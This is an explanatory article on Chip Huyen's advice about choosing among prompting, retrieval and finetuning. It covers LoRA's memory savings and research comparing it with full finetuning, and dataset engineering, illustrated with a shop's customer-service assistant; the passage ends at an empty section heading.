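# Chip Huyen on retrieval, finetuning and dataset engineering

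## Prompting, retrieval, finetuning and LoRA

Chip Huyen is an engineer and writer who works on putting machine learning into products. She was a core developer of NeMo, NVIDIA's generative AI framework, and worked at Snorkel AI, which sells software for labelling training data. She also taught machine learning systems design at Stanford. O'Reilly has published two of her technical books, *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) and *AI Engineering* (2025). The second is for teams that take a language model someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Most of her advice on how to do that is in chapters 5 to 8, which cover prompting, retrieval, finetuning and creating training data, in that order. She has also discussed parts of it in blog posts and interviews.

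### Training a model and adapting it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pre-training starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. Huyen writes in *The AI Engineering Stack*, an excerpt from the first chapter of her book, that pre-training accounted for up to 98% of the computing and data used for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions.

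A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Post-training is all the training after that. It includes supervised finetuning, which uses example instructions paired with the desired responses. It also includes training on preferences or rewards, in which the model writes its own answers and the training favours those that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. Huyen considers post-training and finetuning conceptually the same. People tend to say "post-training" when the model's developer does it and "finetuning" when a team building an application does. The base model that such a team starts from has usually already been through both pre-training and post-training.

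Suppose a shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders, returns and products. Prompting steers the model through the text it receives, without changing its weights. The shop writes instructions (be polite, keep it under a hundred words, never promise a refund) and perhaps adds a few example exchanges, and the software puts all of this before each customer's question. The shop can rewrite the instructions and see the effect within a minute. Huyen notes that many successful applications run on prompts alone, and that prompting is easy enough for a team to try several models and sometimes find one that is unexpectedly good.

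The model cannot learn what is in stock today from instructions, though, and the full catalogue may be too long to include in every prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds the material relevant to each question and puts only that in the prompt. The shop first cuts its manuals and policies into passages and indexes them. When a customer asks whether she can return opened headphones, a retriever selects the few passages that look most relevant, the software adds them to her question, and the model uses them to answer. If the returns policy changes, the shop edits the document.

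Retrievers search in two main ways. Term-based search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, so it works well for product codes. Embedding-based search uses a second model to turn each passage and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. It can match "my kettle is dead" to a passage headed "appliance does not power on", even though they share no words, but it may confuse two product codes that differ by one digit. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

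Finetuning changes some or all of the model's weights. The shop might train the model on conversations its best staff handled, so that it replies as they did. O'Reilly's preview of *Chapter 7. Finetuning* says teams most often finetune to improve how a model follows instructions, particularly on output style and format. Finetuning requires more data and skill than prompting, and the shop then has to maintain its own model.

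### What full finetuning costs in memory

The shop first has to fit the training run onto its hardware. According to the preview, naive finetuning often needs more memory than a single GPU has, which is a main reason so many finetuning techniques exist. A reader's notes on the chapter, *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ (Chip Huyen) chapter 7* (2025), list the factors that determine memory use: how many parameters (individual weights) the model has, how many of them training changes, and how many bytes each number takes.

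Training is a long series of small corrections. The model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the training program measures the error and works backwards through the network to find, for each weight, which way and how strongly a change would affect the error. That figure is the weight's gradient. Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into corrections, keeps two more numbers for every weight: a running average of its gradient and a running average of the gradient's square. Each trainable weight therefore brings three extra numbers with it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number:

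| What the GPU must hold | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 28 GB |
| Total | 56 GB |

Running the same model takes only the 14 GB of weights plus some working memory. Training must also store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which grow with the length and number of examples in a batch.

Real runs often need more than 56 GB. As John Schulman explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), training often stores gradients and optimizer values at higher precision than the weights. If those values take 4 bytes each, the 42 GB in the lower rows becomes 84 GB and the total becomes 98 GB. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar figure, putting full finetuning of a 7-billion-parameter model at over 100 GB in some cases.

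### How LoRA works

Three quarters of the 56 GB depends on the number of weights being trained, so training fewer weights saves memory. Methods that do this are called parameter-efficient finetuning (PEFT), and the best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced it at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021). They started from the guess that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself.

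Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Full finetuning can add any change at all to such a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and dividing it by r lets a team try another rank without searching from scratch for a new learning rate (the size of each correction). B starts at zero and A at random values, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the base model. Training then corrects only A and B, which together form the adapter.

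A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of this class, has 16,777,216 values. With r = 8, B and A have 32,768 each, so LoRA trains 65,536 values, or one for every 256 in the matrix. If roughly that ratio held throughout the 7-billion-parameter model, the 42 GB of gradients and optimizer values would shrink to less than 0.2 GB. Hu and colleagues saw the same effect on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Memory during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, about the size of the weights.

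The saving in computation is smaller, because every example still passes forward and backward through the frozen weights. For an N × N weight matrix W, Thinking Machines Lab count 3N² multiplications per token for full finetuning and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA with rank r, a little over two thirds as many when r is small. LoRA avoids the N² multiplications needed to compute a gradient for W.

QLoRA reduces the remaining 14 GB by storing the frozen weights at lower precision, typically 4 bits each, while training the adapter.

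Adapters are easy to swap because W never changes, so a server can keep one copy of it and add the B and A for each request. If a software firm runs assistants for 100 shops, each with its own finetuned version, a shared W and 100 adapters take about 23.3 million values for that one matrix, compared with 1.68 billion for 100 separate copies. Hu and colleagues did this calculation for the whole of GPT-3, using a smaller adapter, and got 354 GB instead of 35 terabytes.

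The firm could also add BA into W once and store the sum. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, but it works for only one shop. Hu and colleagues noted this limitation in 2021, writing that a server cannot easily process different shops' requests in one batch once the adapters are merged. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this problem but is somewhat slower, and current serving software such as vLLM and SGLang can run many adapters in the same batch.

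### Does LoRA match full finetuning?

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full finetuning. On GPT-3, LoRA scored 74.0% against 73.8% for full finetuning at turning questions into database queries, and 91.6% against 89.5% at judging how two sentences relate in meaning. A rank of 1 was nearly enough to match these results. However, these were narrow tasks for such a large model, and Hu and colleagues said that a small rank would not work for every task, giving the example of a language missing from pre-training.

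Some of the early optimism also came from loose testing. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2022) found that studies reporting that PEFT equalled full finetuning had used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it. With separate data and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA trailed full finetuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

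Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tried harder material in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction examples. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and applied LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tested code with HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The table gives the share of problems solved at each method's best point.

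| Training data | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.263 | 0.224 |
| Code, instruction examples | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.293 | 0.203 |
| Mathematics, instruction examples | 0.642 | 0.634 |

At the highest rank, then, LoRA kept up with full finetuning on instruction examples but fell well behind it on raw text. Rank mattered a good deal for code. After four passes through the instruction examples, LoRA had reached only 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues also examined the changes that full finetuning makes to the weights and found ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those typically used for LoRA. This counts against the original guess, at least for material like this.

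In the same study, LoRA also preserved more of what the model could do before it was finetuned on the code instructions. On three tests of common sense and general knowledge, the model averaged 0.414 after full finetuning and 0.509 after LoRA at rank 64. On mathematics the two methods were nearly level. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even where both methods fit the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain the difference. The advantage is not guaranteed, since LoRA forgot more at large learning rates.

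Schulman's study for Thinking Machines Lab examined when the gap closes. It covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. For supervised finetuning, it used two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, and measured how well the models predicted the text rather than how they scored on benchmarks. High-rank LoRA and full finetuning learned at nearly the same pace. Lower ranks kept up at first, then fell behind as if the adapter had run out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

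That suggests comparing the amount of information in the data with the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab use an earlier estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimate that a dataset carries at most about 1 bit per token. If the shop has 5,000 past conversations of 500 tokens each, they contain at most about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits, more than twice what the shop needs.

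The same calculation explains most of the results in Biderman and colleagues' table. A rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and can store about 1.3 billion bits, but the raw text ran to 20 billion tokens. The calculation doesn't explain the result for code instructions. These came to 73 million tokens, which should have fitted easily into a rank-64 adapter, yet that adapter still performed worse than full finetuning.

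Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since measured the storage directly. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, where a model can improve its predictions only by memorizing. LoRA adapters on a very small model held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, which supports the 2-bit estimate. Full finetuning held 3.95. These figures come from very long training and measure how much an adapter can hold, not how quickly it learns.

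Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA can fall short for reasons other than running out of capacity. Increasing the batch size, the number of examples per correction, hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, and a higher rank did not help, though both methods did best with small batches. The placement of the adapters also mattered. Hu and colleagues had put them only on the attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text. Thinking Machines Lab got much better results from the MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the parameters. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than an MLP-only one with 0.24 billion. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in how much information adapters store. On a small Qwen model, MLP adapters held 2.27 bits per parameter, while attention adapters of about the same size held 0.53.

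Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full finetuning on mathematics, even at rank 1, in reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and learns from a reward. They attribute this to how little information a right-or-wrong reward carries, about 1 bit per attempt. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter.

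Yin, Wu and colleagues later got a different result in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which also used reinforcement learning on mathematics. Full finetuning raised the average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, while LoRA at rank 32 raised it to 42.5% and LoRA at rank 1 did badly. DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, beat both full finetuning and rank-32 LoRA with 46.6%. But their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, and Thinking Machines Lab had found that LoRA does best at about ten times the rate that suits full finetuning. DoRA's lead calls for similar caution, because *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods with a proper search for the best settings for each and found that plain LoRA often equalled or beat the variants.

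*Judging the Judges* (2026) is harder to dismiss. AI judges provided the reward by marking answers against a list of criteria. With the best combination of judges, full finetuning reached a mean reward of 0.330 and LoRA reached 0.295. With one of the single judges, the two scored about the same, at 0.296 and 0.295. The paper suggests that the adapter ran out of capacity. That is hard to reconcile with 1 bit of information per attempt, although a graded mark carries more information than a right-or-wrong one. A poorly chosen learning rate could also produce this pattern.

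Alderete and colleagues show how much the learning rate can affect the result. They trained two small models of 400 million parameters to spot unsafe prompts, with up to 15 runs per condition. At conventional learning rates, full finetuning led by 2 to 3 points. The gap closed when they chose the rates for both methods by the same search. They did this only for the encoder, a type of model that classifies text, and not for its twin, a decoder, which is the type that writes replies. It is therefore still unknown whether the gap would close for a model like the shop's.

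Some differences between LoRA and full finetuning remain after tuning. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on three tasks with three small models, searching over learning rates and ranks. The methods were about equal on database queries. On medical exam questions, LoRA at rank 128 scored 2 to 4 points higher than full finetuning with all three models. On learning a set of altered facts, full finetuning scored at least 4.17 points higher than LoRA at every rank tested. The scores are point estimates, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the result on facts held for all three models.

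Tang and colleagues were not certain why facts are different. Capacity may be part of the reason. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter of fixed rank saturates as new knowledge grows, and that a higher rank raises the limit. A shop that trained an adapter on its catalogue would eventually reach that limit, but a few thousand conversations in the house style should fit easily.

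## When to retrieve and when to finetune

Readers often ask Huyen when to finetune and when to use RAG. According to *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ (Chip Huyen) chapter 7*, her short answer is that finetuning is for form and RAG is for facts. If the shop's assistant quotes last year's returns policy, the shop should put the current policy in the prompt. If the assistant gets the policy right but explains it in four rambling paragraphs, and better instructions don't fix that, finetuning might help.

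The slogan is older than the book. Kadous and Hakhamaneshi used it in 2023 in *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*, a post on the blog of Anyscale, which sells software for running AI applications. Ted Sanders of OpenAI had already given similar advice in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted that April. Sanders called finetuning less reliable for factual recall and compared putting knowledge in the prompt to taking an exam with open notes.

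Kadous and Hakhamaneshi backed the slogan with a small test. They replaced every "Romeo" with "Bob" in a collection of Shakespeare's text, finetuned a 6-billion-parameter model on it, and asked the model to name the man Juliet loved. Four of five completions named Romeo when the prompt said his name began with R, and none of five named Bob when it said B. This was a hard test because finetuning on a small text had to overwrite one of the best-known facts in literature. The result shows that swapping a name is not enough, but it doesn't show that finetuning can never teach a fact.

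### The order of work

The reader's notes and Huyen's own *Chapter Summaries* give roughly this sequence:

1. Improve the instructions in the prompt.
2. Add examples to the prompt, up to about 50.
3. Add simple retrieval, such as term-based search.
4. Try more advanced retrieval, such as combined term-based and embedding-based search, or finetune.
5. If the system still fails, split the task into smaller ones.

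The notes put advanced retrieval ahead of finetuning. In her summary, Huyen says the choice depends on the application and how it fails. She was even more flexible in June 2026, when she said on the Super Data Science Podcast episode *What’s Left to Build When Software Is Free, with Chip Huyen* that the steps need not come in a fixed order. She said a team should see where its system fails and choose the simplest remedy for that failure. If it starts with something complicated, it will struggle to tell which component is at fault.

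She thinks most teams move on from prompting, the first step, too early. Prompts grow to thousands of tokens as people add rules and examples, and when she asks whether anyone on a team has read the whole prompt, the answer is almost always no. One of her own research tools kept overemphasizing companies' New York offices. She traced this to a forgotten example in the prompt, and deleting it fixed the problem. A team that had gone straight to finetuning might have collected hundreds of examples to correct this.

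The case for working in this order rests on four claims:

- Failures are either missing information or wrong behaviour.
- Models use facts in the prompt more reliably than facts added by finetuning.
- Finetuning is the better tool for changing behaviour.
- Serving, upkeep and the arrival of stronger base models make finetuning a last resort.

### Whether failures divide into facts and form

Suppose the shop reads through a week of bad replies and finds two that the rule covers. In one, the assistant lacked information and offered a lamp that had sold out. In the other, the problem was its behaviour, because it was curt with a customer whose parcel was lost.

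Some failures occur even though the information exists. When a shop's customer asked about opened headphones, the retriever returned the policy on opened software. The right information never reached the model, so the shop has to repair its search. In another case, the right passage was in the prompt but the model didn't use it. More facts won't fix that, but training might. Sharon Zhou, a vice president at the chipmaker AMD, told O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that post-training can teach models to use retrieved material well, and that she includes RAG examples in her own training data. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea by finetuning models on questions accompanied by both relevant and irrelevant documents, so that the models learn which to use.

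Domain reasoning doesn't fit under either facts or form. Suppose a customer asks whether a 45-watt charger will run her laptop while she edits video. The prompt contains both specifications and the reply is polite and short, but the answer is wrong because the model doesn't account for the laptop drawing 65 watts under load. The shop could show worked examples in the prompt, switch to a stronger model, have ordinary software compare the wattages, or finetune on worked solutions, but the rule doesn't help it choose among these. According to the reader's notes, the rule has exceptions. It is more useful for starting to diagnose a failure than for classifying every failure.

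### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, too recent for the models to have seen in pre-training. Three models with 7 billion parameters each answered the questions unaided, with retrieved passages, and after further training on the source articles. One version of the training also included GPT-4's rewordings of each passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score about 25%.

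| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained with rewordings | Rewordings and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

Retrieval beat finetuning by a wide margin for every model, and finetuning before retrieval gave slightly worse results than retrieval alone. But training on rewordings of the text helped all three models, and accuracy rose with the number of rewordings. This suggests that some of finetuning's weakness came from the training text.

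Training on new facts can also damage what a model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first asked Google's PaLM 2-M a large set of questions, many times each, to find out which answers it knew. They then finetuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. When the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned the set. With facts the model already half knew, the figures were 43.6% and 43.2%.

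Zhou describes the same danger with a software library. Finetuning can teach a model to chat about version 1 if it learned about that version in pre-training, but finetuning examples about a version 2 it has never seen may teach it to make things up. She would continue pre-training on the new material first, then finetune for behaviour. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest the simpler precaution of stopping training early, which limits the damage but leaves most of the new facts unlearned.

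Models can also have trouble reasoning from facts they learned in training. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through finetuning. One test reversed the facts. For the shop, this would be like training the model on "the K2 kettle replaced the K1" and then asking what replaced the K1. On a set of reversals about fictional people, the model was almost always right when it had the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after ordinary finetuning. Prompting also worked better for simple chains of logic, though the finetuned model could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

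Lampinen and colleagues also put the training facts in the model's prompt, had it write out rewordings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the finetuning data. Finetuning then generalized much better and often beat prompting.

Yang, Band and colleagues took this much further in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024). They took 265 articles and books totalling 1.3 million tokens and had GPT-4 Turbo write 455 million tokens about the people, places and ideas in them and how these were related. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result, then asked it questions about the texts without letting it see them. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, whereas training on the original texts alone lowered it to 38.2%. Llama 3 8B without this training scored 60.4% with retrieval, so training on the rewritten material gave about four fifths of the gain from retrieval. With both, the model scored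 62.6%.

Finetuning can instil facts, then, if the training text presents them in enough different ways. Yang and colleagues needed 350 generated tokens for every original one. At that ratio, a million-token catalogue for the shop would require 350 million tokens of new text, and a price change would make some of it wrong. With retrieval, the shop would only have to edit one document when a price changed. Huyen's advice clearly holds for facts that change. The case is closer for a large, stable body of knowledge, where the two methods may work best together. Balaguer, Benara and colleagues found in *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (2024) that, in agriculture, finetuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points and retrieval added another 5.

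### Preparing documents and letting the model search

All of these results depend on having the right passage in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole dataset there, whereas a retriever selects only some passages. If the answer about the charger depends on two product sheets and the retriever finds only one, the model lacks some of the information it needs.

Huyen advises working on the documents before worrying about the database that stores them, a theme of her October 2025 interview, Lenny's Podcast's *Al Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)*. An unsigned summary of the conversation, *Chip Huyen on AI Engineering* (2025), lists several techniques. The first decision is how long each passage should be. Long passages keep their context, but fewer fit in the prompt. Short ones let the system retrieve from more places, but each may make little sense alone.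 For example, "Returns are accepted within 14 days" is of little use if the heading that limited it to electronics is in another passage.

A team can attach a short summary to each passage so that a search can find it even when the customer uses different words. It can also have a model write questions that each passage answers, and match the customer's question against those. According to the summary, one practitioner reported a large gain from rewriting documentation as questions and answers.

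Documents written for people may also leave out what readers would already know. Huyen's example is a function that returns a value from −1 to 1, where 1 means a high temperature. Without a note on the scale, a model may read the 1 as one degree. The shop might have a product sheet with noise ratings from 1 to 5 and no note on which end is quiet.

In the simplest RAG system, software searches once and passes the results to the model. Huyen treats this as a special case of an agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a retriever. An agent could read the laptop's specification and search again if it also needs the charger's. *Notes on ‘AI Engineering’ (Chip Huyen) chapter 6* (2025) describes this view of RAG as the idea that unites the chapter.

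But extra searches cost money. In the 2026 interview Huyen called web search "painfully expensive". She had asked agents to research questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and some requests cost a dollar or two. She looked at about a thousand page visits and found only 20 distinct pages, because the agent had written many similar queries that led it back to the same ones. The shop can avoid most of this cost by searching its own documents first and limiting how many times the assistant may search.

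### Finetuning for behaviour

Some behaviour is hard to get from instructions. In *Common pitfalls when building generative AI applications* (January 2025), Huyen reports that a startup making sales assistants could not get its models to reliably follow instructions about tone, such as talking like a luxury brand's concierge. A few thousand real conversations may teach a model that tone better than a description would.

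Hamel Husain, a machine learning consultant, defends finetuning in *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?* and agrees with Huyen's division. He considers finetuning best for syntax, style and rules, and would use RAG for context and current facts. One of his examples is Honeycomb's assistant, which turns plain-language questions into the company's own query language. Honeycomb had been putting the language's manual and many examples in the prompt, and finetuning worked better. Husain also wants teams to do as much prompting as they can before finetuning, partly because it shows whether their tests can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

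Hakhamaneshi and Ahmad (2023) show in *Fine-Tuning Llama-2* how much the gain from finetuning depends on the task. Finetuning the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its accuracy from 58% to 98% at turning sentences into a fixed structured format, from 42% to 89% at writing database queries, and from 28% to 47% at school mathematics. The finetuned models beat GPT-4 on some of the narrow tasks, but not on mathematics. A shop whose assistant fails on charger questions should expect a gain closer to the one in mathematics.

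According to the reader's notes, Huyen's example of a small model outperforming a larger one comes from Grammarly, which makes a writing assistant. Its finetuned versions of Google's T5 edited text better than variants of GPT-3 while being 60 times smaller. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *LoRA Land* (2024), where 310 finetuned models beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points across 31 tasks. But GPT-4 received at most one example in its prompt, whereas Huyen would try 50, and the study came from Predibase, which sold finetuning.

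OpenPipe, another company selling training tools, published a stronger case in April 2025. Its agent, ART·E, answers questions by searching an email inbox, as the shop's assistant would search its manuals. OpenPipe used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on questions that GPT-4.1 had written about real emails. ART·E answered 96% of the test questions correctly, compared with 90% for o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. A thousand questions cost $0.85 with ART·E and $55.19 with o3. The facts still came from retrieval, and the model learned how to look for them through training. The test questions were generated the same way as the training questions, though, so the lead might be smaller with real users.

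Prompting has improved as well. *GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model studies its failures and rewrites its own instructions. On some tasks, the method beat reinforcement learning by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. So a failure of behaviour is not by itself a reason to finetune. The case for finetuning is stronger when a narrow task repeats many times and a carefully written prompt has already fallen short.

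### Serving, upkeep and newer models

In the 2026 interview, Huyen called the training step of finetuning fairly straightforward with existing software. Her objection is to the work that follows, when the team has to deploy the model, serve it quickly and cheaply, and decide what to do when a better base model appears. According to the reader's notes, finetuning for one task can also make the model worse at others, and someone must have the budget and expertise to monitor and update it.

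Huyen's emphasis has changed over time. In *Building LLM applications for production* (April 2023), she based the choice between prompting and finetuning on data, performance and cost. She recommended prompting for teams with only a few examples. With hundreds, a team could expect finetuning to make a noticeable difference, though the results might not be much better than those from a good prompt. The advantage of finetuning would tend to grow with more examples. Finetuning could also save money by shortening the prompt. She calculated that removing 1,000 tokens from each of a million requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo would save $2,000.

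At that rate, a shop with 10,000 questions a month would save $20 a month, which would not pay for an hour of an engineer's time. The same shop would save more at OpenPipe's prices, because the finetuned model replaces an expensive one altogether. It would save about $540 a month, before the cost of building and maintaining the model. A company with a hundred times as many questions would save $54,000 a month and could afford a team to build and maintain it.

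By January 2025, Huyen was listing insisting on finetuning "when prompting works" as a common way that teams start with something too complex. In October 2025, on the Lenny's Podcast episode *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen (Nvidia, Stanford, Netflix)* (2025), she discussed a table she had posted on LinkedIn that contrasted what people think improves AI applications with what does. Finetuning was in the first column, and better data and better prompts were in the second. In June 2026, she called finetuning "the last line of defense", but said that it solves many problems and is sometimes necessary.

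The description published with that June episode contains a stronger claim, that Huyen no longer finetunes at all because frontier models overtake finetuned ones every two to three months. In the transcript, she did say that she no longer finetunes because models kept getting better, and that she now spends the time on tools and web search. The two to three months come from a different part of the conversation, where she said companies had told her they work in cycles of about that length, matching the arrival of models with a significant jump in ability. She concluded that a team must check whether its finetuned model can keep up with newer base models, but she did not say that every new release overtakes it.

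Finetuned models sometimes lose their lead this way. Jon Krohn, the host, recalled that his startup had used GPT-4 to create training data for a small Llama model, because GPT-4 needed several calls to do the job. About six months later, a new model could do it all. Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft found something similar in medicine, in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). GPT-4, with well-chosen examples and several attempts at each question, scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had finetuned for medicine. This also suggests that a stronger general model may be a better choice for domain reasoning than a weaker specialised one.

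Prompts need upkeep too. Huyen pointed out in 2023 that a newer model can be better overall but worse at a particular task, so a team may have to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it switches models. A team that keeps its training examples and tests can reuse them when it finetunes the next base model, which is much less work than starting again.

Some companies will also train a model on a team's uploaded examples and host the result. As Zhou presents the advocates' case, a small finetuned model can be private, respond quickly and cost almost nothing to run on hardware a company already owns. But she advises the average enterprise against doing much post-training alone, because running it reliably on many GPUs takes a lot of engineering. She recommends having a small, skilled team test what the latest open models can do with post-training.

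Huyen's practice suits her current work on research tools and labelling, where she can switch to a better model as soon as one comes out. It is weaker evidence of what a company should do if it handles millions of similar requests and already has good examples of the replies it wants. The shop, with 10,000 questions a month, is closer to Huyen's position. It should fix its prompt and documents first, and consider finetuning only if the tone is still wrong or the bill becomes large enough to matter.

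## Quality, coverage and quantity in training data

Suppose the shop has fixed its prompt and documents but the assistant is still curt, so the shop decides to finetune. It has years of conversations between customers and staff, and must choose which ones to train the model on. Huyen calls this work dataset engineering. According to O'Reilly's preview of the chapter, *Dataset Engineering*, the goal is a dataset that lets a team train the best model it can, ideally within its budget.

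Huyen judges a dataset by its quality, coverage and quantity. A reader's notes on the chapter, *Dataset Engineering* (2025), compare these to the quality, mix and amount of a cook's ingredients. A dataset can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a shop trains a model on its customer conversations. If a customer asks about returning opened headphones and the reply correctly explains delivery times, the data has a quality problem, because a model trained on such replies learns to answer a different question from the one asked. If the shop keeps only well-written conversations, it has a coverage problem, because some customers write messages like "hedphones broke??" and the dataset contains none of these. The number of conversations can also be misleading. In 8,000 out of 10,000, customers may ask where a parcel is, with only the order number changing, so the dataset holds little more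 than 2,000 useful examples.

### What counts as good data

Another reader's notes on Huyen's book list six marks of quality:

- The examples are relevant to the task and the period. Conversations about a loyalty scheme that closed in 2019 fail this test.
- They fit what the task requires. If the shop wants short replies, an accurate reply of four paragraphs is a bad example.
- They are consistent, so two members of staff would answer the same question in much the same way.
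- They follow the expected format, with no stray HTML tags or email signatures.
- They are sufficiently unique.
- They comply with the law and company policy, for example on customers' personal data.

Software can catch most formatting errors and duplicates, but a person has to judge whether a reply fits the task, which depends on what the shop wants to teach the model. If the model should work out whether a 45-watt charger will run a laptop, the example responses must show the steps as well as the answer.

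The variety a dataset needs also depends on the application. In the notes' example, a French-to-English translator needs many topics and styles but only one pair of languages, while a global chatbot needs many languages and cultures. The mix of data doesn't have to match real-world proportions. Mathematics, reasoning and code made up nearly half of the training data for Meta's Llama 3, far more than their share of the internet, because they greatly improve a model's reasoning. The shop might likewise include a larger share of complaints than it usually gets, since a curt reply does the most damage when a customer is complaining.

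### Building a dataset of 11,000 examples

Huyen works through an example in which a team starts with a dataset of 10,000 instructions and responses. The table follows the steps in *Dataset Engineering*.

| Step | Instructions | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Find an existing dataset | 10,000 | Not yet checked |
| Remove poor instructions | 9,000 | Not yet checked |
| Remove 3,000 poor responses | 9,000 | 6,000 |
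| Write new responses by hand | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Add instructions on missing topics | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Answer these by hand | 11,000 | 11,000 |

To fill the gaps in the dataset, the team lists the missing topics and writes 100 instruction templates for them. An AI model turns the templates into 2,000 instructions, and people write the responses.

The dataset has grown by only 10%, but people have written 5,000 responses. At ten minutes each, that is about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person. This helps explain why practitioners often tell Huyen that finetuning is easy but getting the data for it is hard.

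### Guidelines, inspection and duplicates

The team has to define a good response before anyone writes 5,000 of them. Huyen considers annotation guidelines, the written rules for people who create or grade examples, among the hardest parts of the work. One of her examples is a LinkedIn chatbot that assessed users' fit for a job. The response "You're a terrible fit" might be correct, but users wanted to know what they lacked and how to close the gap.

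The shop's guidelines would have to cover whether to apologize for a courier's mistake and how to refuse a refund. Several staff could then answer the same few questions. If their answers differ widely, the guidelines are probably unclear. The shop can use the same guidelines to evaluate the finished model.

Huyen also tells teams to read their data. In every project she has worked on, looking at examples for 15 minutes has usually given her an insight that could save hours. Someone reading the shop's conversations might notice that many of the friendliest ones end with a promise to phone the customer. Those replies are polite, relevant and correctly formatted, but they would teach the assistant to promise calls it cannot make.

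Duplicates are harder to find by reading. A program can compare every pair of examples, but 10,000 examples make almost 50 million pairs. Hashing takes less computation because the program computes a short code from each text and compares only the texts whose codes match. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so the shop would need to remove the order numbers from the parcel questions first, or use a hash that gives similar texts similar codes. Duplicates also distort testing, because the model can score well by memorizing a conversation that appears in both the training and test sets.

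### How much data to collect

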